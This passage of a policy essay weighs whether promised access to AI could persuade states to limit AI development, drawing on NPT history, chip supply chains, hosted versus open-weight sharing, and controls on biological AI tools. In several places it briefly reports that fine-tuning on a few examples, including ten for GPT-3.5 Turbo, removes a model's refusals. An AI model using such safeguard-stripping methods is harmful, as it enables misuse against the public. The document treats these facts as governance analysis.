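Verdier finds the same three groups among real countries. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly on the treaty's own terms. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor then under construction and promised to keep its military presence in South Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

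Access to civilian technology mattered even in these cases. Verdier thinks the quick ratifiers stood to gain American fuel for their research reactors, and South Korea was threatened with the loss of civilian supplies. Non-members had been able to buy nuclear material under lighter inspection, but the superpowers had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977 and used it to demand the same full safeguards from non-members as from members. So the model supports the fairly modest conclusion that the superpowers could have done without a general promise of access, but only with some other reward, or a credible penalty, for the states that would otherwise have refused.

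Such efforts can also be slow. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Gibbons attributes most states' support for the nonproliferation regime to decades of painstaking American work, and warns that waning American influence now threatens it. Her 2021 essay gives an example of superpower cooperation. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union detected preparations for a nuclear test in the South African desert and alerted the United States, which pressed South Africa to stop. Yet Gibbons also accepts that interest in peaceful nuclear energy helped bring several states into the NPT early on, and that Article IV is probably one of many reasons they have stayed.

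The Swedish reasoning applies only partly to AI. Sweden had a rival that might build the bomb, but none of Kenya's neighbours is about to train a frontier model, so Kenya would gain little security from joining an agreement. This doesn't matter if an agreement can work without Kenya, so the strength of the case depends on how few states an agreement needs.

### How few states could be enough

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that a small number of firms, in a small number of jurisdictions, control the most important chokepoints in frontier AI. The chip supply chain is the clearest example. The market positions below come from notes to the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

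| Stage | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, with the vast majority | United States |
| Making the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Fabricating the main processor | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced production | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |

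Inspectors could also check chips at the later stages of packaging, testing and server assembly. According to the notes, monitoring would barely affect other electronics, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and specialised circuits.

These countries have different kinds of leverage. Taiwan could interrupt the supply of new chips almost at once. The Netherlands could mainly stop new factories from opening, since the machines ASML has already sold would keep working for some time. None of them could do much about chips that buyers already own, though these lose their value within a few years.

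An agreement among the United States, China and the chip suppliers would therefore cover most of what anyone needs to train a frontier model. How far that is enough depends on what the agreement is supposed to stop:

| Aim | States whose co-operation it needs |
|---|---|
| Stop new frontier training | The United States, China, the chip suppliers and any state with a large enough cluster |
| Stop restricted developers from renting chips abroad | Every state that hosts large data centres |
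| Stop the theft of model weights | The states where developers keep them, and any state that might steal them or shelter a thief |
| Stop misuse of existing models | Potentially every state |

The case for a small coalition is strongest for controlling training, because large training runs need equipment that few states can supply. Misuse is much harder to control, because a gang in a non-member state could use an open-weight model for fraud or hacking without needing anything more from the supply chain, and the coalition could restrict only the release of future weights. More members would help against misuse only if their police could find the people responsible.

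A developer can protect its model weights from theft without any foreign government's consent, and the coalition could require its members' companies to do so. But the coalition would have little leverage over a state that stole a model and already had enough chips to run it.

Hosts of data centres are the most obvious group missing from a small coalition. The United States can threaten to withhold future chips from the Emirates or Malaysia, but someone still has to find out who is renting the chips already there. Smuggling raises the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites the case of three men charged with fraud in Singapore in 2025 for allegedly misrepresenting where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. The controls depended on Singapore's prosecutors, although Singapore is not in the supply-chain table.

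Chesterman thinks effectiveness is perhaps the strongest argument for including more countries, since bad actors can change or hide their location. This is a good reason to want many states to enforce the rules, but it does not show that those states would want access in return.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would act together

Dodge, a researcher at an American defence think tank, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded chip companies, want the United States to deny China advanced AI as broadly as possible and to reject arms control. They expect that China would break any agreement while American courts would hold American companies to it. They also argue that inspectors cannot verify limits on AI, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

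The worry about verification is serious, but it applies more to what people do with a finished model than to large training runs, which need big clusters. A denial strategy also leaves American development free to continue, and Dodge and Hochberg want that development to go as fast as possible. This could make sense to someone who mainly fears Chinese military power, but if frontier AI is dangerous whoever builds it, denying chips to China would address only part of the problem.

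American policy statements have put technological leadership well ahead of shared limits. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Two months later, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, spoke of a "duty to promote American technological leadership". By mid-2026, concern about cyberattacks had led the administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but Chesterman notes that the scheme was voluntary and its benchmarking classified.

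In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. The collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe would need a channel like this, so the announcement is modest evidence that collusion is possible, but a dialogue does not limit anyone's training runs. Washington and Moscow began serious negotiations on the NPT in 1965 and took about two years to submit identical drafts, and by then both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, asked whether China would share the Soviet Union's desire to collude over nuclear weapons. For AI, the same doubt applies to the United States, whose president dismisses warnings about the technology as overblown.

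### Access through bilateral deals

A supplier that needs help from particular states can offer them benefits directly. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends roughly this. The United States and its closest allies would keep frontier training for themselves and provide less powerful computing to partners. The report selects six priority countries for their strategic importance, computing needs and potential for alignment: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom.

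The two Gulf deals of May 2025 show how large such offers can be. The Emirati plan included a five-gigawatt AI campus and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, far more than the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed. The Saudi deal included more than $80 billion of cross-border investment in AI. The parties were still working out the details and security measures when the think tank published its report in July.

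CNAS wants safeguards to ensure that neither Gulf state overtakes the United States in computing power. A deal with that condition would come fairly close to an access bargain, because the recipient would accept a limit on its computing power in return for chips. CNAS also proposes supplying useful AI applications so that partners feel less need for frontier computing of their own. That could work for a government that mainly wants better hospitals or tax collection, but less well for one that wants independence.

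Verdier's model helps explain the appeal of these deals. The United States gives up much less by giving the Emirates what they want than by giving it to everyone, and it doesn't have to reward states whose restraint it can take for granted. But the bilateral deals in his model supplement a treaty that most states have already joined. On their own, the Gulf deals leave nearly every other state with neither a promise of access nor an obligation to hold back. Each new partner also requires another negotiation.

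Deals may also interfere with a wider agreement. Chatham House's *As nuclear negotiations show, US bilateral deal-making is no substitute for multilateralism* (2025) warns that putting bilateral talks with Iran ahead of NPT negotiations could lead to contradictions in how states implement the treaty and put it at risk. Something similar could happen with AI if one state got generous terms in private and its neighbours then refused to sign for less.

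### When a small coalition would stop being enough

The coalition would lose much of its power if China produced competitive chips in large numbers and sold them abroad. CNAS reports that China is putting close to $100 billion into chipmaking through a state investment fund, and expects that this could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. Dodge and Hochberg say that independent estimates expect the present chokepoints to last five to ten years, but they also say that an AI model largely wrote the section of their article containing this figure.

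Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, describes the same problem with nuclear exports. Unless a cartel regulates the trade, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder. Competition also weakens the conditions that any one supplier can set. The United States and its allies generally require nuclear customers to accept the IAEA's stricter inspections, known as the Additional Protocol. Egypt refused but still arranged Russian and Chinese help for its planned reactor at El Dabaa, according to Gibbons. A country that could buy good Chinese chips without inspections would have little reason to accept inspections for American ones.

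Better algorithms would weaken the coalition even if nobody else made chips. CNAS cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only one sixty-fourth as much after four years, and the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could do the work of about a thousand today. The draft's ban on some AI research might slow the trend, but it would not bind researchers outside the coalition.

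Control of training would do little to contain a dangerous model whose weights were already public, because the expensive part would be over. The coalition would also be too small if states with large data centres refused to reveal their customers, or if the United States and China stopped co-operating and each began to supply its own partners.

An offer of access could persuade a data-centre host to admit inspectors, or a chip buyer to stay with suppliers that insist on safeguards, since each has something to give in return. It would do much less about a released model or a training method that needs only a few chips, because even a government willing to co-operate might be unable to find everyone on its territory who was using them.

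## Whether advanced AI can be shared without spreading the danger

Offering AI in return for restraint makes little sense if the offer spreads the capability the parties want to contain. Nuclear suppliers have the same problem, and there is evidence that some civil nuclear aid helped weapons programmes. Critics of sharing can argue that the problem is much worse with AI, because nobody can separate the civilian technology from the dangerous one.

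### Why a civilian version is hard to make

A power reactor and a bomb are different objects, but the same general-purpose AI model can tutor a student, assist a programmer or assist a hacker, depending on the user's request. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough.

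A supplier also cannot take back weights it has shared. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, point out that once a developer has released a whole model openly, some version of it will probably always be available. If testers find a dangerous ability a year later, removing the model from the developer's website will do almost nothing to limit access.

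Chips are physical, so a supplier can count them, but nothing about a chip restricts it to the purpose for which a government bought it. Dennis and colleagues list this flexibility as a reason to share computing power, since the recipient can train new models, adapt existing ones or run applications. It is equally a reason for a cautious supplier to refuse, because a country can import a cluster for weather forecasting and use it to train a model the supplier doesn't know about.

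People who fear superintelligence also object that sharing advanced AI could be dangerous even if nobody misuses it. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every member, and its notes compare the danger from a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. On this view, an honest government with a careless laboratory is as dangerous as a hostile one, so checking the recipient's intentions would not help much.

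This last objection applies mainly to sharing what helps a recipient build more capable AI, such as large numbers of chips or details of training methods. It applies much less to letting a hospital use an existing model, which the same draft would permit. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a model that writes good code can also help engineers build its successor.

### The comparison with reactor fuel

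Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors is 3–5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. An inspector can measure the enrichment level, and a supplier can sell 4% fuel knowing that the buyer could not make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

Enriching uranium to 4.5%, a typical level for reactor fuel, takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, which is weapons-grade. Used fuel also contains plutonium, which a state can extract chemically and use in a bomb without enriching anything. So the separation between civilian and military nuclear technology depends on inspectors and on who owns the enrichment and reprocessing plants, as well as on the fuel.

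Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to uranium's enrichment level, which is why the MIRI draft sets its limits in floating-point operations. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and an inspector can estimate the amount used from the number of chips and how long they ran. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a safe limit would have to keep falling, whereas the definition of weapons-grade uranium stays the same. Removing a model's refusals also costs almost nothing and requires nothing like the industrial plant needed to turn reactor fuel into bomb material.

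Compute is a particularly poor guide to danger in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains that a fairly small model can design new viruses that infect bacteria if its developers fine-tune it on detailed genetic data. A compute limit set for chatbots would miss such a model.

Nuclear safeguards also rely on accounting. If someone removes eight kilograms of plutonium from a store, an inspector can notice the loss. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly states that digital and biological materials are far harder to account for than fissile material, and concludes that the design of verification is the central unsolved problem.

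The comparison with reactor fuel therefore works quite well for chips but badly for weights. Electricity is a better comparison for hosted access. A country that sells power across a border keeps the reactor and the fuel at home, and the buyer gets much of the benefit without receiving anything it could divert. This suggests that suppliers may be able to partly separate AI's benefits from its dangers by choosing how to deliver it, even if they cannot build that separation into the model.

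### Seven ways to share

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three categories: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished AI systems, and money. The main forms differ a good deal in how much control the supplier keeps.

| Category | Form | What the recipient gets | What the supplier can see and stop | How misuse could happen | Effect on self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
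| Resources | Compute in monitored data centres | Time on chips that someone else runs | Sees the customer and the broad type of work; can end access | Users disguise forbidden training as permitted work | Moderate: users choose what to build, within the provider's rules |
| Resources | Exported chips with location or use checks | Its own chips | Sees where they are, or how much training they do; may be able to disable them | Owners tamper with the checks or use older chips | Fairly high, unless the supplier holds an off-switch |
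| Access | Hosted model | Answers from a model it never holds | Can see requests, refuse them and close accounts | Users find ways around the safeguards | Low |
| Access | Hosted model with user vetting | Stronger abilities and fewer refusals | Also knows who is asking | An approved user turns, or someone steals the account | Low, and the supplier decides who is trustworthy |
| Access | Open-weight model | The model itself, to run and alter | Nothing after release | Anyone removes the safeguards | High, for those with chips and skills |
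| Access | Finished application | A tool for one task | Depends on who runs it | Limited by the narrow task | Low if outsiders choose the task |
| Money | Cash | Whatever it buys | Spending reports, and the next payment | Corruption, or spending on dangerous technology | High over spending, but no control over AI |

### Chips and computing power

Governments could pool computing power much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud services for developers in poorer countries. A provider can increase, reduce or end a customer's access at any time. Dennis and colleagues suggest it could also classify its customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

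The treaty draft on the book's website describes some ways to do this. Inspectors could cap the speed of the connections between chips, because large training runs need many chips to exchange data constantly, while running a finished model usually needs less exchange. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work at their own facility and compare the results. Neither check reveals much about the purpose of a small job. The cap would also hinder legitimate training, for example if a Kenyan university wanted to build a large Swahili model.

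For most countries, the monitored data centre would be abroad. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered the chips needed for AI. Sending health records or tax data to another country is a serious step for a government, even if the provider promises privacy.

Exporting the chips avoids that problem, and suppliers could build checks into the hardware. A location check can show that a chip is still in Nairobi, but not who is renting it. To check how chips are used, Gomes favours a proposal called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors its work. That processor could prove a statement such as "this owner trained nothing above the agreed limit" without revealing the model. The chip could also require a digital licence that expires after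 some months, and slow down or stop if the owner does not renew it. Owners could renew the licence without a permanent internet connection.

Who controls the licence matters as much as whether the checks work. If one government controls it, the buyer's use of the chips remains at the supplier's discretion even after the sale. Gomes would require several parties to sign any order to restrict chips, as with nuclear weapons that need more than one person to authorise their use. This would bring the arrangement much closer to access conditional on safeguards, because no supplier could cut off a buyer alone.

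However, the full version of this hardware is still a proposal, and Gomes accepts that chips without it would keep working for years. He also cites researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries. A government that controlled such switches might use them against a commercial rival or a critic as readily as against a dangerous developer.

Some development resources carry very little of this danger. Teaching people to build applications or collecting text in neglected languages gives a country more useful AI without bringing it much closer to building frontier models. Dennis and colleagues mention Aya, a project that gathered training data in dozens of underrepresented languages. But a country can lose the benefit of teaching people if they then leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

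### Hosted models, applications and cash

Hosted access lets the provider watch for trouble and respond. Even the number and pattern of a customer's requests can reveal unusual use. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting also reaches more people than open release, because users need neither expensive hardware nor the skill to install a model. This is a reason to doubt that the most open form of sharing must be the most equal.

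Cost can still be a barrier. Dennis and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model by software cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly income per person in Ethiopia. But the price of a given level of capability has been falling very quickly, so this figure is already a poor guide to what older capabilities cost. Internet access has improved more slowly, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

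Customers can still remove a hosted model's safeguards if the provider lets them fine-tune it. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20, undid its safeguards. But unlike the developer of a released model, the provider of a hosted one can screen the examples, close the account or stop offering fine-tuning.

A provider that controls the model also has control over the recipient. A health service that sends its questions to a foreign company's model shows the company what it is working on and depends on the company for continued access.

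Finished applications are easier to share safely. A program that identifies crop diseases from photographs offers little to a weapons designer, and if it is small enough, the supplier can hand it over. Dennis and colleagues recommend that governments start supporting such tools now rather than wait for a grand agreement. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the tasks. Five applications chosen by a foreign donor give a country some help, but it cannot use them for a sixth problem that the donor did not foresee.

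Cash avoids most of the separability objection because it gives the recipient no model or chips. A recipient could try to spend it on dangerous AI, but would still face whatever controls apply to other buyers. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may value money more than AI of equal cost, since they can spend it on electricity or clinics if they need those more.

The difficulty is getting anyone to pay. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies may find this easy to promise now because their profits may never reach the threshold. Under another proposal, a public fund would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, so payments would rise with the industry's profits. Foreign aid is a discouraging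 precedent. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries gave more than the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income.

A grant also does not give a country's laboratories access to a restricted model if suppliers refuse to provide it.

### Biological AI tools

Peaceful and dangerous uses are hardest to separate in biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or vaccine. Carter and Butchello give the example of tools that predict how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. Vaccine developers need to know both, and so would someone trying to make the virus worse.

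Many of these tools are specialised models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, and they are often free to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

Carter and Butchello propose to match access to the risk of each tool. Their framework asks less of people who use a hosted tool than of people who want to download it:

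| Potential for misuse | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | General model of protein or genetic sequences, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
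| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

The framework depends on deciding which users are legitimate. For low-risk tools, an institutional email address may be enough. At higher levels, the checks might include identity documents, publications, conference attendance, evidence of funding and a call to a colleague. A professor at Oxford can easily provide all of these, but a capable scientist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have no publications, no grant and an email address from a free provider. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such checks are often biased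 against organisations with less funding, particularly in the Global South. People they interviewed wanted flexible criteria and human reviewers. However, reviewers cost money, and making the criteria easier for unknown scientists to meet would probably make them easier for impostors to meet too.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes relying even more heavily on vetting, with three levels of identity checks modelled on those that banks use against money laundering. It argues that filters on a model's output suit biology badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. If it is right about the filters, a scientist who fails the checks cannot safely be given a filtered version instead, so the bias in the checks matters more.

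Restricting data is another option. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed limits on a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data in a paper in *Science*, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Most biological data would stay open. The paper recommends that governments ensure the limits do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes how approved scientists could still use restricted data inside secure computing systems that check their identity and monitor their work.

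Leaving dangerous data out of training is perhaps the closest biology comes to a separate civilian version of AI. It makes a model less dangerous, and some developers have voluntarily left out data on viruses. The protection is incomplete, because anyone who finds the data elsewhere can fine-tune an open model on it. It also hurts people an access promise should help, since a model trained without data on viruses is not much use to someone designing a vaccine. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests for whether models refuse dangerous biological questions, proposes keeping one class of content out of training and reserving another for verified scientists under institutional oversight. It says that nobody has yet systematically introduced such verification for AI in biology.

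OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model, shows how vetted access has worked so far. At its launch in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*). In May, OpenAI opened it to selected American government bodies and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions, and offered to pay for access by vetted developers of defensive tools (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). On 11 September, OpenAI announced that eligible organisations anywhere could apply (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*).

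The terms still favour some users over others, though five months is not a long delay and starting with a small group is a sensible way to test safeguards. The academic plan is for laboratories at American universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, so a university laboratory in Nairobi would apparently have to apply through an organisation with a business agreement. A rich country with a large AI research community can negotiate access that most health ministries cannot. Britain, for example, has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind will look to give the lab trusted access to its leading models.

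Controls on AI are one of several defences against a biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra describes information from a model as one small step towards an attack, which would also require materials, laboratory work and a means of release. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests. The better these later barriers are, the more freely a supplier can safely share AI, although Guerra also says that the risk of the whole process is very hard to test. Poorer countries also have reason to want such barriers, since they usually have fewer resources to respond to an outbreak.

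### A health ministry that wants to design a vaccine

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants a capable model to help develop a vaccine against a new virus. An ordinary hosted model could summarise the research, write analysis software and help plan trials, and the ministry could start using it the same day. But it might well refuse questions about how the virus could mutate to escape immunity, because a weapons designer would ask them too. The scientists would then lose its help at one of the points where they needed it most.

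With vetted access, the scientists could ask those questions. A tool trained on new laboratory data about dangerous viruses would fall into Carter and Butchello's highest risk level. To use a hosted version, the ministry's staff would have to prove their identity and give a reason for using it, which should be easy for a national government. To download it, they would need to document a specific project. A provincial laboratory working with the ministry might struggle to meet either set of requirements, and a dispute over its credentials could delay its work during an outbreak.

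The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, is designing an AI platform for vaccine work, with stricter checks for riskier tools and an automated system that could flag suspicious use. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* says that access at every level should follow clear criteria defined beforehand. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local circumstances, under a governing body that represented the users. Such arrangements would be an improvement on a company's private judgment, but development of the platform is only beginning.

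Monitored computing power would let the ministry adapt a model to samples from its own patients, if it had staff who knew how. An open-weight model would let it do the same on its own machines, keep patient records in Kenya and continue using the model whatever happened to its relations with the supplier. The ministry could also remove any refusals that interfered with its work, but so could everyone else who downloaded the model.

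For vaccine development, the best combination is probably vetted hosted access and cash. A model can propose a vaccine design, but the ministry still has to make it, test it on animals and people, and manufacture it. The laboratory work that slows down a would-be attacker also slows down a vaccine developer, so money for laboratories and trials may be worth more to Kenya than a better model. The ministry would still depend on a foreign company for the model and on a donor for the money.

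A country may not need its own account to benefit from an advanced model. CEPI has applied GPT-Rosalind to vaccine development for the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which involves a strain with no licensed vaccine. If that work succeeds, people in both countries will benefit from the model even though their governments never controlled it. That would satisfy someone who cares mainly about health, but not a minister who objects to being a "mere user" of foreign technology.

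### The case for open weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could make the world less safe. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so downloading one is among the few ways they can get AI that they control. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to unsupervised tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. This would shift the danger rather than reduce it, and authorities would see less of what was happening.

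His prediction is reasonable, but his evidence for it is mostly indirect. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that buyers evade export controls on hardware. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools, but employees ignoring company rules is quite different from a government losing track of dangerous models. Neither case involved a restriction on open weights, and neither shows how much of the restricted activity moved elsewhere and how much stopped. A restriction that displaced half of the misuse and prevented the rest could still be worthwhile.

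His point about fine-tuning is stronger. If a user can also strip the safeguards from a hosted model, banning open release solves only part of the problem. But the provider of a hosted model can respond, as the GPT-3.5 example shows, so his point is a reason to control hosted fine-tuning as well as to doubt a ban on open weights.

Gomes proposes letting weights circulate and putting the controls into the chips that run them. This fits badly with his account of how people use open models, because many now run on ordinary consumer machines, which hardware checks on data-centre chips would not cover. For the most capable models, he proposes tying each copy to approved hardware to prevent unauthorised copying. These models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, since nobody could copy them freely, so this part of his plan looks more like controlled export than a defence of open release.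 He accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme, and his narrower claim that governments should offer a supervised alternative before they close off access holds up well.

Open release matters more when open models are close to the best closed ones. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues judged the gap to be relatively small. More recently, RAND tested several open-weight models for biological risks and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. It also found that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. The gap may be larger in other areas, such as long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

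A gap of any size between closed and open models only delays the problem. If open models reach a dangerous level a year after closed ones do, strict controls on the closed models give governments a year to improve DNA screening or repair vulnerable software. But the gap may not matter to a country that wants to use AI, because a model that was the best in the world last year can still translate medical leaflets.

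### What open release leaves to offer

Open-weight models already give much of the world a benefit that an access bargain might otherwise have promised. People in more than 150 countries downloaded Meta's Llama 2, and India has made open models central to its plans for domestic applications. Their governments did not have to limit AI development in return, so the models give states no reason to join a bargain that requires such limits.

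Freely downloadable models weaken the bargain between suppliers and recipient states. A supplier cannot reward restraint with a model that anyone can download, and it cannot take back a released model from a state that breaks its commitments. A state that can download a good model has less reason to accept inspections in return for a slightly better one.

But open release is a much less secure benefit than it looks. It depends on a few companies that have no obligation to keep releasing their models. Most ministries lack the hardware to run the largest models, so their staff would be running smaller versions. An agreement that stopped further frontier training would also stop new open frontier models. Under the MIRI draft, Kenya could keep the models it had already downloaded, but it would wait a long time for better ones.

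Suppliers could still offer states things they cannot get by downloading a model: computing power to run larger models, vetted access to restricted biological tools, help adapting models to local needs, and money. They could reserve all of these for states that accept limits, and withdraw most of them from a state that broke the agreement. Withholding tools for developing vaccines would be hard to defend, however, because an outbreak in a country that refused to sign could spread to those that did.

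## Whether nuclear assistance brought states into the NPT

Diplomats often describe civilian nuclear technology as the reward that sustains the NPT. Access to it may have led states to join, kept members compliant, or both, and it may also have helped some recipients towards a bomb. The best evidence concerns joining. It suggests that a few important states ratified the treaty because they feared losing nuclear supplies, and that the general promise in Article IV had much less influence.

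### What the United States thought it was giving

Dane Swango examined American diplomatic records to see how much nuclear assistance mattered to the treaty's design, and concluded that the United States gave up little by accepting Article IV. *Forum on "The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime"* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews, reports his finding that Washington kept its earlier policy of deciding on nuclear co-operation according to "broader U.S. interests". Swango argues that if the treaty had been a trade, the negotiators should have shared an understanding that assistance was given in exchange for nonproliferation commitments. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) quotes his conclusion that "no such understanding existed".

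This fits William Foster's refusal in March 1968 to promise more than general co-operation. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, the negotiators also rejected attempts by several governments to add specific obligations to share information and materials.

But Swango's evidence comes from one supplier's files. Gheorghe wished for an analysis of Soviet thinking on Article IV as well. The recipients may also have valued the promise more than either superpower did. Jonathan Hunt's dissertation, *Into the bargain*, argues that states without nuclear weapons wrote their own preferences into the treaty, partly because the superpowers needed broad international support to make it legitimate. The two accounts are compatible, since Washington gave up little by accepting the better wording that Latin American delegations won.

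The United States sometimes used nuclear co-operation to persuade states to sign the NPT. It supported a British plan to work with the Netherlands and West Germany to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, because it believed this would make West Germany more likely to sign. The Belfer Center's *Iran and North Korea* judges that offering nuclear co-operation in return for nonproliferation commitments worked reasonably well until the mid-1970s, while the United States dominated the market.

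The US government was much less willing to make threats. In January 1969 President Richard Nixon told his National Security Council that there was to be "no arm twisting of other states on the NPT issue", and a written directive to the same effect followed.

### Italy, Japan and South Korea

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it peaceful. O'Mahoney uses declassified documents to study three states that had held back from ratifying the NPT, the final legal step of joining, but did so within about two years of the test.

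The explosion initially made ratification less likely. A senior official in the Italian foreign ministry argued that Italy would be better off outside the treaty, and one collection of essays included a call for Italian nuclear weapons. In Japan, Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka announced that the government was reconsidering whether to ratify.

But the test also changed policy in the supplier countries. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made India's plutonium, was particularly embarrassed. When Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, the Canadians said they would seriously consider Italy's request for uranium only after Italy had ratified the treaty. American officials hinted that nuclear fuel, technology and export loans would also be harder to obtain. These threats were serious because Italy was planning four more nuclear power plants after the 1973 oil crisis.

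Italy asked for a waiver that would have given it the safeguards its suppliers required without joining the NPT, but the other governments refused. It ratified the treaty on 2 May 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained to one of his ambassadors that Western suppliers of uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification".

Japan was a more awkward case because Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had privately discouraged it from ratifying. In January 1972 Nixon told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that Japan might "take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", and then asked him to forget the remark. The United States also weakened its position in 1974 by offering reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty. Japanese opponents of the treaty pointed out that a country could evidently get American fuel without ratifying.

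The Ford administration had to undo both mistakes. It repeatedly assured Tokyo that it wanted Japan to ratify the treaty, and it tightened the conditions on the Egyptian and Israeli deals, which then stalled. Suppliers also began meeting in London to restrict exports. By early 1976, people in Japan's nuclear industry had become convinced that future supplies depended on the treaty, and a government representative told a parliamentary committee that staying out would harm Japanese nuclear power. Japan ratified the treaty that June.

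Verdier and many other scholars credit American pressure for South Korea's ratification of the NPT in April 1975, citing a senator's resolution that March to defer a loan for a nuclear power plant. O'Mahoney finds an earlier cause in the Canadian cabinet's decision on 19 December 1974 to sell South Korea a reactor only if it ratified. Canada's foreign minister told Seoul of the condition on 6 January. On 26 February, before the senator introduced his resolution on 7 March, a Canadian diplomat learned in confidence that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify.

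| State | What it stood to lose | Who applied the pressure | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A Canadian power reactor and a research reactor | Canada | 23 April 1975 |
| Italy | Canadian uranium, American fuel and loans | Canada openly, the United States by hints | 2 May 1975 |
| Japan | Fuel and technology | Mainly the United States | 8 June 1976 |

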